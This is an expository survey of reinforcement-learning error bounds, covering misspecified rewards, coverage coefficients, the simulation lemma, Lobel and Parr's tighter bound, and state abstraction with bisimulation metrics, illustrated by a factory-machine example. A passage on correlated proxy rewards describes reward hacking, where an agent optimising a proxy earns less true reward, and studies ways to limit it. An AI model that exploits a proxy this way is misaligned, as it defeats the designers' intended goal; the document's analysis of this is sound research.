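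Skalse and colleagues measured how well the distances correlate with the losses of optimal policies in random tasks with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC metric that uses the same norms as EPIC. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, whose actual distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward, with other altered rewards in between. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly, but the value for the harmless shaped copy was mostly estimation error.

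### When only the average error is small

When a reward function is learned, nobody knows the error in each of its entries, and a test on held-out data gives only the average error on that data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study one source of these errors, the simplified models of human behaviour that algorithms use to infer people's preferences from their actions.

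Suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the training data. Its true reward is 0 but its learned reward is 1, and the learned reward is exact everywhere else. The average error is 0.001. If the error were at most 0.001 in every state, the loss at γ = 0.99 would be at most 0.2. But if the agent can enter this state at any time and stay there, the learned reward gives it 1 at every step, so it prefers staying there to a policy that truly earns 0.9 at every step. The loss is about 90 out of a possible 100.

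In the occupancy formula, the error counts about a thousand times as much because the agent spends almost all its time in a state that had a weight of 0.001 in the data. Jiang and Xie's coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the ratio between the agent's occupancy and the data's weight. If C bounds this ratio for both the agent's policy and the best one, the value loss is at most 2C/(1−γ) times the average absolute error.

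Training usually minimises the average squared error instead. Call it ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under the policy is then at most √(Cε), and the value loss is at most

2√(Cε)/(1−γ)

In the example, ε is 0.001 and C is 1000, so √(Cε) is 1, which equals the reward error at every step once the agent is in the bad state. A second learned reward that is off by 0.1 everywhere, in unknown directions, has an average squared error of 0.01 on a test set, ten times that of the first, but it lowers the learned policy's value by at most 20. Selecting the reward model with the lower test error would therefore pick the first one, whose policy loses 90 in value.

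No bound that uses only C and ε can grow more slowly than √(Cε), as an example with a single decision shows. Suppose action A has a reward of 0.29 and action B has a reward of 0, and B makes up 1% of the data, so C is 100. A learned reward that is exact for A and 0.3 too high for B has an average squared error ε of 0.0009. The agent chooses B and loses 0.29, just under the √(Cε) of 0.3. In general, overstating the reward of an action that makes up 1/C of the data by √(Cε) produces an average squared error of exactly ε, and can make the agent lose almost √(Cε).

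*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of the same order for contextual bandits, one-step problems where the agent sees a context, picks one action and receives one reward. Its coverage coefficient C uses one over the probability that the data-collecting policy picks a given action, averaged over contexts. If the agent picks the action with the highest learned reward, its loss is at most 2√((C−1)ε), which is 0.59 in the example, about twice the actual loss.

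In this bound, C has to cover every action that some candidate reward function might rank highest. Lee and colleagues also analyse a cautious agent that subtracts a penalty from each policy's estimated value, with a larger penalty for policies that the data cover less well. For this agent, C only has to cover the best policy. The agent has a reason to avoid the rare state in the earlier example, because the data contain so little information about it. However, the designer has to know how likely the data-collecting policy was to choose each action, as well as a limit on ε.

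The error ε in their bound also leaves out anything common to all actions in the same context, because it can't affect the choice between them. This suggests training on differences between rewards instead of the rewards themselves. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which fitting the rewards themselves fails and fitting differences finds the best action. They also tried both methods for choosing among a language model's responses to a prompt. With 512 scored responses per training prompt, fitting differences reduced the loss by 10% to 24%, depending on the source of the scores. But in their simulations, fitting the rewards themselves gave lower losses when the data rarely contained two usefully different actions for the same context and the rewards had no large common component.

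### Proxy rewards that correlate with the true one

Another way to describe an imperfect reward is by its correlation with the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2025). A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the steps a known reference policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

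The definition puts no constraint on states that the reference policy never visits, and the true reward there may be arbitrarily bad. For a policy π that stays within the visited states, Liu and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ r × P − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The improvement is the change in average true reward per step compared with the reference policy, in units of the true reward's standard deviation under that policy. P is the corresponding change in the proxy, in units of its own standard deviation. χ² measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of (ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's steps, where the ratio is π's occupancy divided by the reference policy's.

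The formula follows from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes r × P. Only the remainder's size is known, so in the worst case the remainder is lowest where π spends more time than the reference policy.

A high correlation between learned and true reward can guarantee little, as the state with 0.1% of the data shows. Suppose the reference policy generated the data, and the true rewards in the other states average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is then 0.994. For a policy that always stays in the bad state, P is 1.66 and χ² is 999. The formula allows the average true reward to fall by 1.66 standard deviations, or 0.5 per step, and it does fall by that much, from 0.5 to 0.

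A less extreme policy would be safe with the same proxy. If a policy spreads its time evenly over a share p of the reference policy's steps, χ² is 1/p − 1. If that policy also gains one standard deviation on the proxy, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy when p is at least 1.1%.

Liu and colleagues train agents to maximise this guaranteed improvement, which penalises a policy for moving away from the reference policy. In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier penalty. The method's weakness is that the designer has to guess r, the correlation with a reward that nobody observes. In the example, a designer who assumed r was 0.999 instead of 0.994 would calculate a guaranteed improvement of 0.25 standard deviations for the policy that earns nothing.

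## What does the simulation lemma add when the transitions are wrong too?

An agent that learns the effects of its actions from experience usually has the transition probabilities slightly wrong as well as the rewards. The simulation lemma bounds the evaluation error when both are wrong. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on exploration, where an agent has to decide when it has tried an action often enough to rely on its estimates. Lobel and Parr explain that Kearns and Singh used the lemma to bound the error in a policy's value using the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state.

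The first half of that calculation is statistical. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* give a formula for the number of trials when an agent can try every action in every state equally often. For the factory machine, with its two states and two actions, the formula requires about 32,000 trials of each action in each state to bring the transition error ε_T below 0.02 with 95% probability. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it requires about 3.5 million trials of each. The second half is the simulation lemma, which bounds the value lost when ε_T is 0.02.

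Kearns and Singh limited the error in each individual probability. In 2003, Kakade, Kearns and Langford instead limited the error in the whole next-state distribution, which is the form used here. The two measures of error differ greatly in large tasks. If each of 1,000 next-state probabilities is off by 0.00002, the L1 distance between the true and approximate distributions is 0.02.

### Why transition errors cost more than reward errors

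In its usual form, the lemma states that for every policy and every starting state

evaluation error ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The proof extends the recursion for rewards alone, D ≤ ε_R + γD, where D is the largest difference between the policy's two values over all states. Wrong transitions add one more term. The approximate task may have moved a share ε_T/2 of the probability between next states, at worst from a state worth V_MAX to a state worth 0. This changes the average value of the next state by ε_T/2 × 1/(1−γ). After discounting, we have

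D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

The first term is the reward-only bound from before. The second has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) because a wrong reward changes the return only by the size of its own error, whereas a wrong transition puts the agent in a different state and can change every reward after that. Take γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02. The reward error contributes up to 0.01 per step. The transition error misplaces 1% of the probability per step, and each misplacement can change the value from the next step onward by up to V_MAX, or 100. Discounted by one step, that contributes up to 0.99 per step. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, the reward term comes to 1 and the transition term to 99.

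Some versions of the lemma have a larger constant. In *Approximate Planning*, the transition term is twice as large as it needs to be because it multiplies V_MAX by the full L1 distance, which counts misplaced probability twice.

### Which transition errors matter

The recursion assumes the worst state at every step. If we instead follow the policy through the states it visits, we get an exact equation. Write e(s, a) for the approximate reward minus the true one, as before, and Δ(s, a) for the amount by which the wrong transitions change the expected value of the next state:

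Δ(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of [P̂(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, a)] × V^π(s′)

Here P and P̂ are the true and approximate transition probabilities. Then

V̂(π) − V(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × average of [e(s, a) + γΔ(s, a)]

where the average uses the policy's occupancy measure in the approximate task. *Approximate Planning* proves this by substituting the recursion into itself again and again. When the transitions are exact, Δ is zero everywhere and only the reward errors remain.

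If the operator puts the chance of wear at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the error moves a probability of 0.1 from Good to Worn. Under the policy that repairs a Worn machine, a Good machine is worth 0.92 more than a Worn one, so Δ is −0.1 × 0.92 = −0.092. Starting from Good, the policy spends 8.47 discounted days running a Good machine in the approximate task, so the evaluation error is 8.47 × 0.9 × (−0.092), or −0.70. The usual form of the lemma gives a bound of 9 because it covers the case where the misplaced probability moves from a state worth 10 to one worth nothing. Replacing V_MAX in the proof with the actual range of values, 0.92, lowers the bound to 0.83.

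A transition error thus matters only where it changes the value of the next state. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static is useless for predicting the next image, but every policy has the same value in it as in the real room. If a simulator predicts the static wrongly, ε_T can be close to its maximum of 2 with no evaluation error.

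Dann and colleagues also prove a mirrored version of the equation for exact rewards, which takes the occupancy measure from the true task and the values from the approximate one. This version is often easier to use because a designer can calculate values in the simulator and sample the true occupancy by running the policy. It also shows that the uniform ε_T in the lemma can be replaced by the average L1 distance along the policy's true path.

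Designers rarely measure that distance directly. They usually train a simulator to assign high probability to the transitions in the data, so the natural measure of its error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of true to predicted probability. By a standard inequality that Dann and colleagues use, the average L1 distance is at most √(2 × average KL divergence). A divergence of 0.0002 per step therefore allows an average L1 distance of up to 0.02. To halve this bound, the designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

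The exact equation also helps explain why an agent needs fewer trials than the lemma's bound. *Approximate Planning* uses the lemma to show that the total number of trials needed for a given value loss grows at most as |S|²|A|/(1−γ)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, and reports that the best possible rate is |S||A|/(1−γ)³. For 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, the first rate is 100,000 times the second. Most of this gap comes from requiring an accurate estimate of the whole next-state distribution, when the agent needs only the average value of the next state.

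### More misplaced probability than exists

The usual form has another weakness even when values do range from 0 to V_MAX. Its transition term equals the discounted sum of t × ε_T/2 over all steps t. This amounts to assuming that the share of probability in the wrong states grows by ε_T/2 at every step and that each misplaced unit loses a full reward. With ε_T = 0.02, the assumed share reaches 100% after 100 steps and then keeps growing.

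| Steps | Misplaced share assumed by the usual form | Largest share possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 200 | 200% | 87% |
| 500 | 500% | 99.3% |

Lobel and Parr get the correct share by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 minus half the L1 distance, so it is 1 when the distributions are identical. At each step, at most a share ε_T/2 of the overlapping probability separates, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1−ε_T/2)^t. The recursion is wrong because it takes another ε_T/2 from the whole distribution at each step, including the part that is already misplaced.

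At γ = 0.99, the usual transition term is 99. Capping the misplaced share at 100% would reduce the term to 63, and using the overlap reduces it to 49.7.

The rest of the proof concerns rewards. Suppose the policy is worth more in the true task (if not, swap the two tasks). Let m be the overlap after t steps.

- On the overlapping part, the rewards differ by at most ε_R, which contributes at most ε_R × m.
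- On the remaining share 1−m, the true task pays at most 1 per unit of probability and the approximate task pays at least 0, which contributes at most 1−m.

The difference at step t is at most 1 − (1−ε_R)m, which is largest when the overlap is smallest. Substituting (1−ε_T/2)^t for m and taking the discounted sum gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

evaluation error ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

They show that the bound is tight using a two-state task with no choice of actions. In the true task, the agent stays in the first state forever and receives a reward of 1 at each step, so the state's value is V_MAX. In the approximate task, the first state gives a reward of 1−ε_R and leads with probability ε_T/2 to the second state, where the agent stays forever and receives no reward. The first state's value is then (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)), which differs from V_MAX by exactly the bound. With ε_R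 = 0.01, ε_T = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the first state's value is 100 in the true task and 49.7 in the approximate one.

Lobel and Parr point out that the transition error acts like a lower discount factor. A 1% daily chance of losing all future income reduces the value of that income as much as discounting it by another 1% a day. In the example, the transition error lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. Even if γ is very close to 1, the effective horizon in the approximate task can't exceed 2/ε_T, which is 100 steps here.

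For the same two errors, the bounds compare as follows.

| γ | V_MAX | Usual form | Lobel and Parr's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound as a share of V_MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.2 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 | 91% |

At γ = 0.9, the usual form and the new bound are about equally good. Lobel and Parr show that the usual form is the linear approximation to their bound for small errors, so no bound that is linear in ε_R and ε_T can be better near zero. Once ε_T exceeds about 1−γ, the usual form keeps growing with the square of the effective horizon, while the new bound levels off below V_MAX. But a guarantee that a policy's value is off by at most 910 out of 1,000 is hardly more useful than no guarantee. Since the new bound is tight, only further assumptions about the task can improve it. For the machine with the wrong chance of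 wear, the new bound is 4.7, about half the usual form's 9 but still nearly seven times the actual error of 0.70.

The same method works for episodes of H steps without discounting. The usual form is then Hε_R + ε_T H(H−1)/4, and Lobel and Parr's bound is

H − (1−ε_R) × (2/ε_T) × (1 − (1−ε_T/2)^H)

With the same errors as in the table, the bound for a 20-step episode is 2.1 under the usual form and 1.97 under the new one. For a 200-step episode, the usual form gives a vacuous bound of 201, while the new one gives 114. If the only reward comes at the last step, a reward error counts only once, but transition errors still accumulate over the earlier steps. After 199 transitions, up to 86% of the probability may be in the wrong states, so the expected reward can be wrong by almost as much.

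Lobel and Parr also apply the method to options, which are actions that last several steps, such as walking to another room. An earlier bound by Abel and colleagues (2020) grows with the square of the effective horizon. With ten abstract states, γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per option and an error of 0.001 in each transition entry, the earlier bound is 200 and Lobel and Parr's is 48.

### How much value an agent can lose

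Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight for the error in evaluating a single policy. To bound value loss, they double it by the same argument as for rewards alone, but they do not claim that the doubled bound is tight. At γ = 0.99 the doubled bound is 100.5, which is just over V_MAX and therefore vacuous.

The doubled bound has an older relative. Mastin and Jaillet (2012), in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, bounded value loss directly for exact rewards. They measure transition error by the misplaced share k, which is ε_T/2, and their bound is

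value loss ≤ 2γk/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−k)))

This is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's bound with ε_R set to zero. Mastin and Jaillet corrected the recursion by multiplying the error carried over from the next step by γ(1−k), instead of the γ in the usual proof. If an adversary uses a share k of the probability to create a new error, only the remaining 1−k can carry existing errors.

Mastin and Jaillet also constructed a task that reaches their bound. The agent chooses between two paths at the start. The estimated model underestimates the value of the good path and overestimates that of the bad one, so the two look equal, and a tiny extra reward then makes the agent choose the bad path. Their example has no discounting and a fixed number of steps, at most (1−k)/k. They state that similar examples exist with discounting but don't give one.

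Such an example is easy to construct, even with reward errors. Suppose an agent chooses once between two jobs and starts work the same day. A promoted worker earns 1 a day forever, and a dismissed worker never earns anything again. Let γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02.

| Job | True pay per day | True 1% daily risk | Pay in the approximate task | 1% daily risk in the approximate task | True value | Approximate value |
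|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | promotion | 0.10 | dismissal | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| B | 0 | dismissal | 0.01 | promotion | 0 | 0.92 |

The jobs tie in the approximate task, so an agent may take B and lose 1.83. This is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's bound of 0.92, so the factor of two is necessary here. An arbitrarily small change in pay breaks the tie in favour of B.

At γ = 0.99, the same errors can make the agent lose everything. In the true task, job A pays 1 a day and job B pays nothing, with no chance of promotion or dismissal in either. In the approximate task, A pays 0.99 with a 1% daily risk of dismissal, and B pays 0.01 with a 1% daily chance of promotion. Job A then looks worth 49.7 and job B 50.3, so the agent takes B and earns nothing when it could have earned 100. The doubled bound is vacuous here because a total loss is possible.

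These examples extend to other errors and discount factors. The quantity that matters is

2ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ))

If it is below 1, let job A truly pay this amount per day, and let promotion and dismissal each have a daily probability of ε_T/2. The loss then equals the doubled bound. If it is 1 or more, the second pair of jobs gives a loss of V_MAX. So the doubled bound, capped at V_MAX, is the best possible bound on value loss that uses only ε_R, ε_T and γ. With exact rewards, a loss of V_MAX becomes possible once ε_T reaches about 2(1−γ), which is 0.002 at γ = 0.999.

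Both examples require errors that all favor the worse choice and a decision that the agent can never reverse. Mastin and Jaillet expect tight cases to be unlikely in practice. In the factory, an agent that overestimates the chance of wear loses only 0.26 in value when it starts from Worn. The doubled bound allows a loss of 9.5, and the doubled usual form allows 18 on a scale that ends at 10.

### Training simulators against the bound

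*CyberWorld* (2026), a paper on learned simulators for automated cyber defence, still uses the older form. It bounds evaluation error by 2γε/(1−γ)² for rewards up to 1, where ε is the sum of two modelling errors, and doubles this to bound value loss. At γ = 0.99, the evaluation bound alone exceeds V_MAX once ε is above about 0.005.

Lobel and Parr's bound agrees with the older one for small errors and is tighter for larger ones. Dann and colleagues cite Lobel and Parr as evidence that the lemma's dependence on the horizon is tight, and conclude that improvements have to come from changing what a simulator is trained to do, not from better analysis of the gap. That is correct only for small errors. Dann and colleagues motivate one of their training methods with the older kind of bound, 1/(1−γ)² times the largest misplaced share. If that share is 1% and γ is 0.99, that bound is 100, while Lobel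 and Parr's bound for exact rewards is 49.7.

Their proposal for training does not depend on this point. They want the simulator with the smallest worst-case evaluation error over all policies. If that error is small, so is the value loss from training in the simulator, even if it predicts many irrelevant details badly. Checking every policy is impossible, so they train a second agent in the real environment and reward it for reaching states and actions where the simulator's predictions are wrong. They then retrain the simulator on the data this agent collects, and repeat.

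In five simulated control tasks, Dann and colleagues started with data containing few examples of difficult dynamics, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. Their method reduced prediction error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2, compared with a simulator fitted only to the initial data. For a pendulum, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. This trade is worthwhile if errors in those regions affect value most. But only their method received additional data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new training objective.

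A second experiment measured how much reward the policies earned. Each method had a million steps in the real environment to build a simulator, and a new agent then trained only in that simulator. Policies from Dann and colleagues' simulators came close to the best achievable reward in all four tasks. Policies from the comparison simulators, which were trained by maximum likelihood on data from a reward-seeking agent, failed in three. The methods again differed in both data collection and training objective, but the result does show that a simulator trained on a million real steps can still fail to produce a good policy if those steps come from the wrong parts of the environment.

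## What is lost when states with similar rewards and transitions are merged?

The simulation lemma compares two tasks that have the same states, so it doesn't apply directly when merging leaves the abstract task with fewer states than the true one. The best policy for the true task may choose different actions in two merged states, and the abstract task cannot represent such a policy. The proof therefore needs an extra step, although the resulting bound looks almost the same.

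### Building the abstract task

Suppose the factory owns two models of its machine. Model B wears out more often than Model A but produces more when Worn. As before, repairing earns nothing that day and returns the machine to Good, and γ is 0.9.

| State | Reward for running | Chance of wearing out that day |
|---|---|---|
| Good A | 1 | 0.08 |
| Good B | 1 | 0.12 |
| Worn A | 0.75 | already Worn |
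| Worn B | 0.85 | already Worn |

An agent that ignores the model has only two abstract states, Good and Worn. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, build the abstract task by giving each ground state s a weight w(s), so that the weights in each group add up to 1. For a group x and an action a,

R_φ(x, a) = sum over s in x of w(s) × R(s, a)

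P_φ(x′|x, a) = sum over s in x of w(s) × P(x′|s, a)

Here φ maps ground states to groups, and P(x′|s, a) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in the group x′. With equal weights, a Worn machine earns 0.8 a day and a Good one wears out with probability 0.1. This is the two-state machine from the earlier sections, for which repairing is the best policy.

The construction works with any weights. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, point out that an agent learning from its own experience in effect weights each state by how often it visits that state, and they suggest a simple average when nothing else is known. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, use the same averaging with one set of weights for costs and another for transitions.

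The weights can change the policy, however. If 90% of the factory's data come from Model B, the abstract Worn machine earns 0.84 a day and the abstract Good one wears out with probability 0.116. The agent then never repairs, which is right for Model B but loses 0.90 starting from Worn A. With equal weights, the agent always repairs, which is right for Model A but loses 0.38 starting from Worn B.

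### Merging without loss

In a bisimulation, merged states have, for every action, the same reward and the same probability of reaching each group, though they can lead to different states within a group. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) describes how to find the coarsest such grouping. The algorithm starts with all states in one group and splits any group whose members differ in reward or in their probability of reaching one of the current groups. It stops when no more splits are needed, and takes O(|A||S|³) operations.

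An agent loses nothing by merging states in this way, because the merged states have the same immediate rewards and the same future prospects. But even a tiny difference prevents a merge. In the factory, the algorithm separates Worn A from Worn B because their rewards differ, and then Good A from Good B because they wear out into different groups. It would do the same if the rewards differed by a millionth. Ferns and colleagues note that the probabilities in most models are estimates, so even truly equivalent states will usually look slightly different.

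### The bound for approximate merging

Approximate bisimulation allows small disagreements. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure them by comparing each ground state with the average for its group:

- ε_R is the largest difference between R(s, a) and R_φ(φ(s), a).
- ε_T is the largest L1 distance between the ground state's probabilities of reaching each group and the abstract ones.

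In the factory with equal weights, ε_R is 0.05, from the Worn machines, and ε_T is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, from the Good ones.

To bound the value loss, we begin by comparing the optimal values of the two tasks. Let D be the largest difference between a ground state's optimal value and the optimal value of its group in the abstract task. Suppose an agent takes the same action in a ground state and in the corresponding abstract state. Three things can make the results differ:

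- The reward can differ by at most ε_R.
- The next ground state and its group can differ in value by at most D, or γD after discounting.
- Probability misplaced between groups can cost at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)), as in the simulation lemma.

These limits hold for every action, so they hold for the difference between the best actions' values too. Therefore D ≤ ε_R + γD + γε_T/(2(1−γ)), and

D ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

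Next, we compare the lifted policy's value in the ground task with its value in the abstract task. The recursion is the same, except that the policy now picks the action in both tasks, so the same limit applies. And because the policy is optimal in the abstract task, its value there is the abstract optimal value, the number we used in the first comparison. The true optimal value and the lifted policy's true value are thus both within this limit of the same number, which gives

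value loss ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(1−γ)²

Ravindran and Barto derive the same bound, for abstract rewards that span a range of 1, from results Ward Whitt published in 1978. If the abstract rewards span a smaller range, the transition term in their bound shrinks in proportion, because the groups' values can't differ by as much as V_MAX. They warn that the loss can be unlimited when γ = 1.

The bound is twice the usual form of the simulation lemma, so it also counts more misplaced probability than exists. Lobel and Parr's correction also applies here. An intermediate task keeps all the ground states but gives each one its group's average reward and average probability of reaching every other group. Within the group it reaches, the probability is split as in the true task. The lifted policy is optimal in this intermediate task, which differs from the true one by exactly ε_R and ε_T. The loss is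 therefore at most twice Lobel and Parr's bound.

### The four-state factory

With equal weights, the lifted policy repairs every Worn machine.

| State | Optimal value | Abstract optimal value | Lifted policy's true value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good A | 9.33 | 9.17 | 9.33 | 0 |
| Good B | 9.22 | 9.17 | 9.03 | 0.20 |
| Worn A | 8.40 | 8.26 | 8.40 | 0 |
| Worn B | 8.50 | 8.26 | 8.12 | 0.38 |

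For Worn B, the abstract task underestimates the optimal value by 0.24 and overestimates the lifted policy's value by 0.13. The loss is the sum of these two errors. The bound is 2.3 for each error, or 4.6 in total. With Lobel and Parr's correction, the bound is 3.9.

Most of the excess comes from assuming that a misplaced unit of probability changes the value by V_MAX, which is 10 here, when the abstract values of Good and Worn differ by only 0.92. Ravindran and Barto's proof contains a tighter bound, 2K/(1−γ), where K is the largest error that a single step causes when we use the abstract optimal values for the next day. For a Good machine, the wrong chance of wear causes an error of 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.92, or 0.017. For a Worn machine, the wrong reward causes an error of 0.05. K is therefore 0.05, and the loss is at most 1.0. The general formula instead adds the largest reward error to the largest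 transition error, as if both occurred in the same state.

### Why two published bounds are larger

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues covers an abstract task that the agent estimates from data. With unlimited data, the part due to estimation vanishes and the remaining bound is

2ε_R/(1−γ)² + γε_T/(1−γ)³

This bound is larger than the two-step bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which in the factory means 46 instead of 4.6. Jiang and colleagues say that their theorem tightens earlier bounds, including Ravindran and Barto's, but the part of their bound due to merging is no tighter. They acknowledge that a 2008 result by Paduraru and colleagues is tighter by a factor of 1/(1−γ) when there are enough data.

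The same extra factor appeared for rewards alone, when we bounded the loss using the table of optimal action values. The lemmas of Jiang and colleagues imply that the abstract action values differ from Q* by at most ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²). Multiplying this limit by 2/(1−γ) gives their bound, since 2/(1−γ) is the most an agent can lose per unit of error in an arbitrary table. The two-step proof avoids the extra factor by comparing policies directly, as the reward-only proof did.

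The bound of Abel and colleagues is larger still. They merge states only if the rewards differ by at most ε and the probabilities of reaching each group also differ by at most ε. Their bound on the value loss is

(2ε + 2γε(|S|−1))/(1−γ)³

where |S| is the number of ground states. The two Worn machines' rewards differ by 0.1, so ε must be at least 0.1, and the bound is 740.

| Bound for the factory (V_MAX = 10) | Value loss allowed |
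|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0.38 |
| Largest one-step error, 2K/(1−γ) | 1.0 |
| Twice Lobel and Parr's bound | 3.9 |
| Two-step bound, as in Ravindran and Barto | 4.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, unlimited data | 46 |
| Abel and colleagues | 740 |

The published bound includes the number of states because Abel and colleagues limit the error for each group separately, and small errors in many groups can add up to a large L1 distance. With 1,000 groups and ε = 0.001, the distance can reach 1, which means that half the probability is in the wrong place. In general, ε_T is at most ε times the number of groups. The L1 distance already includes this sum, so a bound that uses ε_T needs no separate count of states. The number of groups would also be enough to convert between the two errors, and it can be far smaller than |S|. For a task with a million ground states and ten groups, the published bound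 has a factor of nearly a million, but a factor of ten would be enough.

How error is measured explains only part of the gap between the bounds in the factory example. If we convert ε = 0.1 into ε_R = 0.1 and ε_T = 0.2, the two-step bound gives 20, which is still vacuous but 37 times smaller than 740. The rest of the gap comes from the powers of 1/(1−γ). Abel and colleagues first bound how far Q* can differ between merged states, which introduces one factor of 1/(1−γ), and then apply their theorem for merging states with similar Q*, which adds two more.

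### A gap in the proof

The bound on the difference in Q* contains a mistake. At that point, the proof has to limit the effect of different transitions on the value of the next state:

sum over groups x, and over states s′ in x, of [P(s′|s₁, a) − P(s′|s₂, a)] × V*(s′)

Abel and colleagues replace V*(s′) with V_MAX, take it out of the sum, and then use the condition that s₁ and s₂ have nearly the same probability of reaching each group. But within a group, the differences in probability can be positive for some states and negative for others. If s₁ leads to a valuable state and s₂ to a worthless one in the same group, these differences add up to zero even though the difference in value is large.

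A small example shows how much this matters. Two workers, Ann and Bob, earn nothing at present. Each day Ann has a 0.1% chance of promotion to a job that pays 1 a day forever, and Bob has none. Let γ be 0.99. Ann and Bob have the same reward, and their probabilities of reaching each group differ by 0.001, so we can merge them with ε = 0.001. The proof's intermediate step limits the difference between their values to

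0.001 + 0.99 × 100 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.199

Ann's position is worth 9.0 and Bob's is worth 0. Most of the difference arises because Ann keeps her chance of promotion on days when she isn't promoted, while Bob still has none. The condition on group totals doesn't capture this because both stay in the same group.

The final bound is nevertheless correct, because it follows from Ravindran and Barto's theorem. Each reward is within ε of its group's average, and the L1 distance is at most ε times the number of groups, so the loss is at most

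2ε/(1−γ) + γε × (number of groups)/(1−γ)²

If at least two states have been merged, there are at most |S|−1 groups, and this expression is smaller than the published bound. If no states have been merged, there is no loss. The two-step proof doesn't have the same problem because it multiplies the transition errors by the abstract values, which are the same for every member of a group and so can be factored out of the within-group sum.

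### Bisimulation metrics

A rule that merges all states within ε of each other needs a measure of distance. Separate limits on rewards and transitions are one option, but they treat every move between groups as equally serious, even if the groups are nearly identical. Ferns and colleagues instead define a distance that takes into account how similar the next states are:

d(s, t) = largest value over actions a of [c_R × |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T × T_d(s, t, a)]

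T_d is the Kantorovich distance between the two next-state distributions. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, T_d is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from state u to state v takes d(u, v) units of work. The distance d is therefore defined in terms of itself. To compute it, we start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they converge. A natural choice for the constants is c_R = 1−γ and c_T = γ, which keeps every distance between 0 and 1.

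The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it changes smoothly when the rewards or probabilities change. It also limits the difference in optimal value, since Ferns and colleagues prove that

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)/c_R

In the factory, the distance between Worn A and Worn B is 0.1. If both run forever, their rewards differ by 0.1 a day, which adds up to 1 over the effective horizon, and multiplying by c_R = 0.1 gives the distance. The distance between Good A and Good B is 0.057. The distances imply that the optimal values differ by at most 1.0 for the Worn pair and 0.57 for the Good pair. The true differences are 0.10 and 0.11.

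The distance does not depend on which actions are worth taking, so it can be a poor guide to which merges are harmless. Good B and Worn B are 0.072 apart, closer than the two Worn machines, and merging just those two would lose no value because running is the best action in both. The two Good machines can also share an action safely. The factory's loss comes from merging the two Worn machines, which need different actions.

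Ferns and colleagues show that if every state lies within ε of its group's central state, a state's optimal value differs from its group's by at most 2ε/(c_R(1−γ)), or 2ε/(1−γ)² with the natural constants. For the factory, with ε = 0.1, this bound is 20. A finer version, which uses each state's average distance to the members of its group, gives 5.0 for the Worn machines, where the true difference is at most 0.24.

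These bounds apply to optimal values, not to the lifted policy. The same argument limits the error in each abstract action value to 2ε/(1−γ)², and the theorem about tables then limits the value loss to 4ε/(1−γ)³. The power of 1/(1−γ) is high partly because ε is on a scale where 1 corresponds to a difference of V_MAX in value, so one of the three factors only converts ε back to units of reward.

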